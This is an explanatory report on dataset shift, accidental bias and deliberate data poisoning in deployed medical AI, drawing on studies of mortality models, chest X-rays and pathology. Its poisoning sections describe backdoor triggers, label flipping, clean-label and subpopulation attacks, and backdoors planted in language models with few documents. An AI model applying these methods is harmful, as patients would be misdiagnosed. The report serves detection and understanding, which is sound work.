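# Dataset shift and data poisoning in deployed medical AI: how each arises and how each is detected

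## How a clinical AI model is trained, deployed and scored

A clinical AI model uses data about a patient, such as blood results or an X-ray image, to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or outcome. Developers gather records of past patients whose outcomes are known, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit those outcomes. This works only if the records are accurate and future patients resemble past ones. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, caused by changes in patients, equipment or medical practice. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Either can make a model's predictions less accurate without producing an error message.

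### One model, from records to ward

Duke University Health System, a three-hospital group in North Carolina, built a model that estimates at admission whether an adult will die during the hospital stay. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) describe how they built and tested it. They began with 43,180 hospitalizations at the group's main hospital between October 2014 and December 2015. From each record they took 57 items (demographics, laboratory tests, vital signs, drugs), all from before the order to admit, and turned them into 195 numerical inputs. The outcome label, which is the true outcome used to train the model and later to score its predictions, came from a single field in the discharge record, "expired".

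The algorithm could use the absence of a test, such as a glucose measurement, as information, because doctors order tests for reasons. This is sensible, but it means that the model partly learned the test-ordering habits of Duke's staff in 2015.

Labels need to be checked as carefully as inputs. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, describes an algorithm that US health systems used to allocate extra care. Its label was future cost, used as a proxy for need. Black patients had cost less at the same level of illness, largely because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm failed to identify many who needed help.

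The Duke team trained the model on a random 75% of the hospitalizations and held back the rest for testing. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A second step adjusts the raw scores to match the death rates in the data. The model's AUROC on the held-back quarter was 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome (here, death) gets a higher score than a random patient without it; random guessing gives 0.5.

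A held-back quarter of the data is a weak test when it comes from the same hospital and months as the training data, because both portions share whatever was peculiar to that place and time. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this internal validation and reserves "external validation" for tests on patients from another place, time or setting. In this report, external validation means only testing on hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Duke's model scored 0.89 and 0.84 at two community hospitals in the group, and 0.85 on patients from 2018 at the original hospital.

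The model then ran silently from February to April 2019, scoring live records at five every morning and storing the scores where no clinician could see them. Its AUROC over 5,273 hospitalizations was 0.86.

Deployment often changes the model as well as its data. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) model that predicts death after surgery. The original model had 58 inputs, but the live version used only 32 because the live data feed had limited capacity and some inputs, such as the procedure code, did not exist until after the operation. AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.870. Part of that drop probably comes from a difference in patients, because the original test included outpatients, while the live version covered only inpatients at the larger and higher-acuity hospital.

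A hospital eventually retrains its model on newer records, and the cycle repeats with any shift or poisoning that has entered the data since the last training. The table shows where each can enter. The right-hand column lists opportunities for attack rather than recorded attacks.

| Stage | How the data can change by accident | Where someone could change it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | One patient group or one scanner dominates the records | A person with write access edits records or adds false ones |
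| Labelling | Staff enter the wrong outcome, or the label stands for something else, such as cost | An annotator or intruder flips outcome labels |
| Training | A processing error mixes up units | An outside supplier provides a dataset that someone has altered |
| Internal testing | The test portion shares the faults of the training portion | Altered records fall into the test portion too and flatter the score |
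| Deployment | A new laboratory assay returns different numbers for the same blood | False entries in live records distort predictions now and wait for the next training run |
| Retraining | Care that the model prompted has changed the outcomes | Records planted since launch become training data |

### Dataset shift in symbols

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and dataset shift is any difference between p(x, y) in training and p(x, y) in use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

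p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome. The standard kinds of shift are named after the distribution that changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, while the diagnostic logic stays the same. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of influenza, which more patients have in winter, though a case looks the same as it did in summer. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x). If a new treatment saves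 patients who would have died a year earlier with the same blood results, a model trained on the older records will overestimate their risk of death.

These are idealizations, and real shifts usually mix them. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* makes this point about label shift, arguing that hospitals differ in how common a disease is because they differ in how common its causes are. Two hospitals may both see a lot of pneumonia, but if it is mostly bacterial at one and mostly viral at the other, p(x | y) differs along with p(y). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the condition that p(y | x) stays fixed under covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor can easily affect both the inputs and the outcome.

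A change in how hospitals code diagnoses can cause more than one kind of dataset shift at once. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, a period in which US hospitals replaced one catalogue of diagnosis and procedure codes (ICD-9, about 13,000 codes) with another (ICD-10, about 68,000). Both the mix of codes (covariate shift) and the relation between certain codes and death (concept drift) changed. The death rate held steady, so there was no label shift. Models that predicted in-hospital death did best on years from the same side of the changeover as their training data, even though the team had grouped the codes of both systems into common chapters. The anonymized dates can be off by a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but the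 main conclusions held when the team repeated the analysis with three-year blocks.

Dolin and colleagues also list falsified patient records among the causes of covariate shift. Tampering and a new laboratory machine may change the statistics of the inputs in similar ways.

### What the scores measure

To act on a model's scores, a hospital sets a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a nurse responding to them notices. At a threshold of 0.04, Brajer and colleagues found a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 91%. That meant about 12 alerts for every 100 admissions, of which 1.5 were correct. Raising the threshold to 0.20 cut the alerts to about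 two per 100 admissions, a third of them correct, but lowered sensitivity to 29%.

AUROC covers all thresholds at once and depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the size of the probabilities it gives them. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the estimate for a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

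Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which AUROC does not measure. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a group of 894 women, but the group had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. Some models are not presented as calibrated. Wingert and colleagues warn that an output above 0.5 from the UCLA model does not mean a 50% chance of death.

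Positive predictive value depends on the patients as much as on the model. With prevalence π (the share of patients who have the condition), it equals

sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Take a chest X-ray classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 patients in each of two settings.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
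|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, about 47% | 16 of 114, about 14% |

The model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same in both columns, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from nearly one in two to one in seven. This share changes more over a wider range of prevalence. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports that the positive predictive value of a recommendation to biopsy rises from 29% to 95% as the assumed share of malignant nodules rises from 5% to 70%. Duke saw a smaller change in practice. Deaths fell from 3.0% of hospitalizations in the training data to 1.6% in the silent run, and at a fixed sensitivity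 of 60% the positive predictive value dropped from 12% to 8.5%, while AUROC barely changed.

Calibration also worsens under the same shift. Under pure label shift, a patient's correct odds of disease are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old prevalence odds. If a classifier correctly gave a patient a 50% probability of disease when prevalence was 10%, that probability should fall to about 16% when prevalence is 2%, but the model still returns 50%. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) and found that calibration error generally grew with the gap in prevalence. They also reviewed 53 papers that had used the same datasets and found that one mentioned recalibration.

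The worked example suits an X-ray classifier better than a predictor of death. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains why. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a different mix of patients changes p(y) but not p(x | y), and the model keeps its AUROC but loses calibration. In prognosis, the patient's present state causes the later outcome, so a different mix changes p(x) but not p(y | x), and a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. Van Amsterdam checked this against published validations of 342 cardiovascular models and found that AUROC varied more for the prognostic ones, but the evidence is limited because only 11 of the models were diagnostic.

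All of this makes a fall in performance harder to interpret. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million veterans for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Nineteen inputs had shifted, including outpatient visits and telehealth use, and the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. The study's cutoff flags the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, and sensitivity stayed near 48%. The flagged veterans who had the outcome were therefore 48% of 3.0%, or 1.4% of all veterans, which gives a positive predictive value of 14% when 10% are flagged. The rarer outcome thus accounts for nearly the whole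 drop. If it became rarer because the pandemic kept people out of hospital who would earlier have gone in, that is concept drift. The team also retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to the drop, but this did not reduce it.

### Outcome labels arrive late or never

Every measure in the previous section needs y, which a hospital does not yet have when the model runs. The wait is a few days for most patients when the outcome is in-hospital death, and 90 days for the veterans' model. The developers of the *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)*, a set of models at a four-hospital system in Illinois, could not test their predictor of death within 180 days on new patients because the death data had not come in when they wrote their paper. For an X-ray classifier, y may never arrive. If the classifier wrongly clears a patient and the doctor sends that patient home, perhaps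 nobody orders the scan that would have shown the error. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

Labels that arrive quickly can still be few. Duke's two-month silent run yielded 84 deaths, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.83 to 0.90, so a real decline of 0.02 or 0.03 could go undetected.

Much monitoring therefore uses only the data the hospital already has, which are the inputs and the model's predictions. Guan and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring: software compares recent inputs or predictions with those from an earlier period and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. This method can detect covariate shift, which is by definition a change in p(x). It can usually detect label shift too, because p(x) combines inputs from patients with and without the condition. If pneumonia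 becomes more common, for example, more X-rays will show it. Pure concept drift doesn't change p(x), so the model receives the same inputs and returns the same predictions. The fact that those predictions are no longer correct cannot be detected from any amount of unlabelled data.

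## Accidental bias and deliberate poisoning: what separates them

A model can also be wrong from its first day in use because its training data were wrong. The fault is called dataset bias if it is an accidental systematic error or imbalance in the data, and data poisoning if someone planted it deliberately. The difference matters to a hospital because an attacker may still have access to its records, but bias and poisoning can produce the same model with the same errors.

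### Where accidental bias comes from

Dataset bias can enter through the choice of patients, the instruments that measure them, or the way staff and software assign outcome labels.

Chest X-ray collections show the effect of who is sampled. Patients under 20 supply 2.2% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 0.9% of those in CheXpert, two public collections widely used for training. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on these two, on a third from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three together (707,626 images). They measured how often a model returned "no finding" for a patient whose label recorded a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public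 insurance for people on low incomes. The opposite error, flagging a healthy patient as ill, was rarer in the same groups. The models were therefore biased towards calling these patients healthy, which random noise would not explain.

Small numbers explain only part of the disparity, because the smallest subgroups did not consistently fare worst. The pattern reversed in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 were underdiagnosed most. This may be because its patients are unusual, since the NIH hospital admits only people with an illness that its researchers are studying. But the collection also uses different labels, and its test set has only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

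Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are a well-documented case of measurement bias. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID patients at home. They compared the readings with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients and measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker skin than for lighter skin. This difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin, depending on the device.

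Hospital records seem to contain a similar error from bedside oximeters, which the study did not assess. *Bias in vital signs* reports that models could infer patients' ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.72 when they used oximeter readings, but only 0.60 when they used readings from an arterial line. A risk model that uses oximeter readings without correcting for this error will tend to underestimate the danger to patients with darker skin, even if every outcome label is right.

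The algorithm that used future cost as a proxy for medical need had a labelling fault because its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. It predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, so checking its accuracy by race would not have revealed the fault.

The chest X-ray labels are also open to doubt. Software extracted them from clinical reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may already contain doctors' underdiagnosis. If so, testing against them cannot measure how much error the model adds. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) raised this kind of objection. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*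 later found similar gaps in a newer type of model, which learns from images and text together. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. That result also comes from MIMIC, so it does not settle the question about the labels.

### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by the attacker's aim. An availability attack degrades the model for everyone. A targeted attack changes predictions for a few chosen cases or, in a variant called subpopulation poisoning, for a whole group of patients. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker could add a small white square to some training X-rays and label them all "no finding". The model would learn to label any X-ray with the square "no finding", whatever else the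 image shows.

Attackers can change labels, inputs or both. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label, for example from "pneumonia" to "no finding" on an X-ray. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the image but not its label, which suits someone who can submit images but can't control their labels. A radiologist who rechecks labels against images can catch flipped labels, but may approve every record in a clean-label attack.

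Tampering with an input at the time of use is called evasion, not poisoning. It leaves the training data and the model unchanged, and only the altered input gets a wrong answer. NIST's examples include a man who, according to US prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service. A backdoor attack normally combines poisoning and evasion, because the attacker poisons the training data and later puts the trigger into a live input.

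### Bias and poisoning compared

| | Accidental bias | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody set out to change the model | Someone did |
| Where the affected records lie | Wherever the faulty device, habit or labelling rule was in use | Wherever the attacker had access, such as one account or one upload |
| Performance on ordinary test data | Often good, because the test records share the fault | Poor after an availability attack; overall scores change little after a targeted or backdoor attack |
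| More data from the same source | Repeats the error, unless it brings in patients who were missing | Dilutes flipped labels if the new records are clean, but does little against a backdoor |
| Who gains | Perhaps someone, by accident | The attacker, or so the attacker hopes |

The effect of more data depends on whether clean records contradict the poisoned ones. If an attacker has flipped labels in one patient group, each new, correctly labelled patient from that group dilutes the false labels. NIST accordingly says that the number of records needed for subpopulation poisoning is proportional to the size of the group. A backdoor trigger appears in few or no clean records, so more clean data hardly weakens it. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor in a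 language model stayed nearly constant as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). This result is weaker evidence about X-ray classifiers.

The fact that someone gains from a model's bias is only weak evidence of poisoning, because accidental bias also benefits some people. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) lists possible motives for poisoning, including harm to a particular population, sabotage of an institution, an advantage over a competitor and personal profit. Yet the cost-based algorithm gave white patients places in a care programme that sicker Black patients should have had, and it could do so without anyone planning it.

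### Why intent cannot be read from the model

A training algorithm has no information about why anyone wrote the records it receives. Given the same records, settings and random numbers, it produces the same model whether a false label was a clerk's mistake or deliberate sabotage.

Two research teams ran nearly the same experiment but described it differently. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) relabelled 25% of the patients with disease in one group as healthy to simulate underdiagnosis bias. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) relabelled between 5% and 100% of the pneumonia patients in one group as having no finding, and called it an attack.

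Jones and colleagues also explain when such relabelling does damage. Write a for a patient's group. The share of positive labels among patients with image x is then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

Suppose two equally large groups of patients, A and B, have the same kind of image, and 60% of each group has the disease. If someone relabels a quarter of the diseased patients in group B as healthy, only 45% of that group is labeled positive. A model that can identify a patient's group from the image learns a probability of 60% for group A and 45% for group B, so at a threshold of 50% it misses the diseased patients in group B. Otherwise, it learns the average, 52.5%, and still flags both groups.

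The experiments fit this account. Models can recognise a patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from retinal photographs. False labels reduced accuracy for the mislabelled group and left the other group mostly unharmed when recognition was good, but caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the AUROC was below 0.9. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found that the harm fell mainly on the targeted group, and for most groups it persisted on two outside datasets whose labels they had not altered. They call the attack undetectable, meaning that overall performance barely changes. Measuring sensitivity separately for each group would reveal the damage, though not its cause.

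Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can tell a planted trigger, even an artificial one, from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some training photographs of cats, left the labels correct, and found that adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball pushes a model towards "tennis ball" in the same way without any tampering, because of how that class looks in the original data. Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes predictions most. That may work well for a crude trigger, but the strongest feature in a hospital's data could also be one that nobody planted.

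Inspecting a finished model can suggest tampering where there was none, and it can miss tampering that did occur. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports weaknesses that work like backdoors in models trained on clean data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. The second result requires control of the training, which most people with access to patient records do not have.

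The trigger can also be the appearance of a demographic group. Everyone in the group then carries the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with live images, and the errors look like an ordinary health disparity. Abtahi describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a radiology model starts missing early lung cancers in certain groups. Staff mistake the errors for a known disparity, and years pass before anyone finds the cause. The resemblance is plausible, but the figure of 250 is doubtful because it comes from research on backdoors, whereas here correctly labelled cancers from the same groups would counteract the poisoned images. The attack would probably succeed with 250 images only if the training data held few such cancers.

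### Two models with the same errors

Suppose two hospitals each train a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays, using software that labels each image from the radiologist's report. At the first hospital, the software misreads a phrase that radiologists use mostly for younger patients. At the second, the software works properly, but someone later changes labels in the database. An independent panel has confirmed pneumonia in all 1,000 test patients. All the numbers in the table are invented.

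| | Biased model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, patients 40 and over | 720 of 800 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Sensitivity, patients under 40 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Overall sensitivity | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| False "no finding" labels among 2,000 training patients under 40 with pneumonia | 500 | 500 |
| False labels that reappear when the software rereads the original reports | 500 | 0 |
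| False labels that were correct in the oldest backup | 0 | 500 |
| Source of the changes in the access log | No changes | One account, on two nights |

The first four rows are the same in both cases, so neither the models' errors nor a count of false labels can distinguish them. The last three rows do differ, but all three depend on records the hospital kept from before the problem was discovered. Even these records don't prove intent, because a technician running a faulty clean-up script could leave the same log entries as an attacker. The hospital would have to find out whether anyone had ordered the change and whether the account's owner had made it. If an attacker had also altered the reports and the backups, the second case might look like the first.

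Before a hospital has examined any of this evidence, accidental bias is a more likely explanation than deliberate poisoning. Researchers have repeatedly documented bias in medical data, while the real-world poisoning incidents that NIST lists involved a chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-scanning service.

### Unclear cases

People sometimes enter false records deliberately without meaning to affect a model. An annotator who is paid per image and clicks "no finding" to finish sooner knows that some of the labels are wrong, but isn't trying to change what the model learns. These wrong labels are therefore dataset bias rather than poisoning. They still help attackers, because labelling errors are so common that, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, an attacker's flipped labels may be hard to notice among them.

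Billing can distort records in a similar way. A hospital that records more severe diagnoses because insurers pay more for them is falsifying data on purpose, but to deceive the insurer. A model trained on those records will overstate how ill such patients are, and this too is bias. It becomes poisoning if the hospital inflates the diagnoses because it knows a model will learn from them, such as one that will set its future payments, though the diagnosis codes could be the same in both cases.

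False medical text on the web raises the same problem for language models. If a page promoting a useless cancer cure ends up in a model's training data, it counts as poisoning, in the sense used here, only if someone posted it so that models would repeat the claim. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberate scenario in which a company promotes one drug for every kind of pain by releasing a few documents online. The publication date can sometimes rule out poisoning, since a page written before anyone trained language models on web text cannot have been aimed at them. For newer pages, evidence of intent has to come from whoever posted them.

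## Why complex models learn features of the hospital, and how to test for it

A chest X-ray classifier can learn to recognise which hospital took an image and use that as evidence of disease. This form of dataset bias arises when hospitals differ both in how their images look and in what share of their patients are ill. The classifier may identify the hospital from a metal letter that technicians place beside the patient, the brand of scanner, or the way software compresses the file. Such hospital-specific features, often called shortcuts, predict the outcome in the training data but have no medical bearing on it.

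### How training rewards a hospital-specific feature

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. Any feature that predicts the label reduces the loss, regardless of why it predicts the label. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, a shadow in the lung and a sign that the image came from that hospital both help the model predict pneumonia.

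Disease rates can differ greatly between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but on only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Part of the gap was probably a real difference in disease, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part probably came from labelling, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. Either cause is enough to make the hospital predictive of the label.

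The hospital system must also be identifiable from the images, and the same team showed that it is. They trained a network to identify the system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of images from Indiana University's network. The metal markers helped but were not necessary. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

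Recognising the hospital lowers a model's training loss. It also raises the test score when the test images are held back from the same hospitals, because they share the training images' scanners and disease rates.

Learning features of the hospital differs from memorising individual patients, which statisticians call overfitting. A flexible model can store the details of one patient's ribs with that patient's label, but new patients have different ribs, so the score on held-back patients falls and the developers notice. Zech and colleagues checked their models on a separate set of patients throughout training and stopped when the score no longer improved. At the two hospitals used for training, they also never split one patient's images between the training and held-back sets. These precautions guard against memorisation but not against learning hospital-specific features, because the held-back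 patients share those features.

### Two hospitals, worked through

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 20 of which do. A useless model ignores the lungs and gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score. AUROC compares each of the 320 images with pneumonia against each of the 1,680 without it and measures how often the image with pneumonia scores higher, counting a tie as half a win.

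| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Right order |
| From B | From A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrong order |
| From A | From A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie |
| From B | From B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie |

The AUROC is (294,000 + ½ × 229,600) / 537,600, or about 0.76. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

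A real model combines the hospital with what it finds in the lungs. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the correct calculation is

odds of pneumonia = (likelihood ratio of the findings) × (odds of pneumonia at that hospital)

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the findings occur in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. The odds are 300 to 700 at A and 20 to 980 at B, a ratio of exactly 21. An image whose findings justify a 5% probability at B therefore justifies about 53% at A. A model that learns this is making the best possible predictions for A and B, so no amount of further training on their data will remove the habit.

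The model fails at a third hospital, C, which has A's brand of scanner but B's rate of pneumonia. It predicts 53% where the correct probability is 5%. If all of C's images look like A's, every patient's predicted odds are 21 times too high. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUROC looks normal even though the calibration is badly wrong. If C has two kinds of scanner, only some patients get the inflated odds, which makes the ranking worse as well.

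### What the X-ray studies found

Zech and colleagues found the same pattern as in the worked example in real data. They trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined. When they scored each hospital's images separately, the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

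The network scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training images for this task. That is well below 0.931, but networks trained only on images from the NIH or only on images from Mount Sinai scored lower there (0.725 and 0.756). These differences are uncertain because the Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia. On this evidence, pooling the hospitals' images made the test score misleading but did not clearly make the model worse.

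To isolate the effect of disease rates, the team then built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The second column below shows the result of the two-hospital arithmetic for each set, and the last two show the measured AUROCs.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | Measured, same two hospitals | Measured, Indiana |
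|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and this gain is firmly established. Its scores on the Indiana data fell, but each has a confidence interval of roughly 0.09 on either side, and all five rest on the same 39 images. A loss elsewhere is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

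Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one scanner's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

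In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined how much such clues could contribute to a model's performance. They took 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture, and tried to predict 20 things from each image. All 20 were predictable to some extent. The AUROC was 1.00 for the model of scanner used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Without the image, details of the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89.

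The team then changed which patients were in the test set, without changing the fracture model. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they chose an image without one from a similar patient. Matching patients on more variables left the model fewer clues other than the fracture itself.

| How the team chose images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
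| Also same body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also same scanner, department and other process details | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than chance, so this model was barely detecting fractures. It was also a weak model, since the team had passed the images through a network trained on everyday photographs, compressed the result to ten numbers and fitted a logistic regression to those. That process may lose a fine crack in a bone, though it keeps the look of a scanner. When the team repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.99 with and without matching. That model had twice as many training images, looked only at the hip joint and kept the image at high resolution. However, Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match when testing it, so this result is somewhat less secure than it looks.

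COVID-19 produced the most extreme case, because many developers took their positive and negative images from different places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach in its first dataset, which combined 408 positive images from scientific articles and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the label. The models did well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

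DeGrave and colleagues next looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the prediction, often highlighted the left-right markers and the image borders. The team tested the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the markers were acting much like a backdoor trigger, though no attacker had put them there.

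### Whether large pretrained models still encode the hospital

Those studies used older networks. Many developers today start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a vast collection of images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developer trains a small classifier on these lists. Training a foundation model on images from many hospitals might teach it to ignore the differences between them.

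Pathology is a good place to check, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

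robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value below 1 means the centre affects the representation more than the cancer does. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the other, Virchow2, scored 1.2. Using logistic regression on Phikon-v2's representations, the team identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

This affected predictions. The team used a simple classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and examined the neighbours that led to its mistakes. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest neighbours did. A different classifier might be less affected, because it could learn to give little weight to the parts of the representation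 that reflect the centre.

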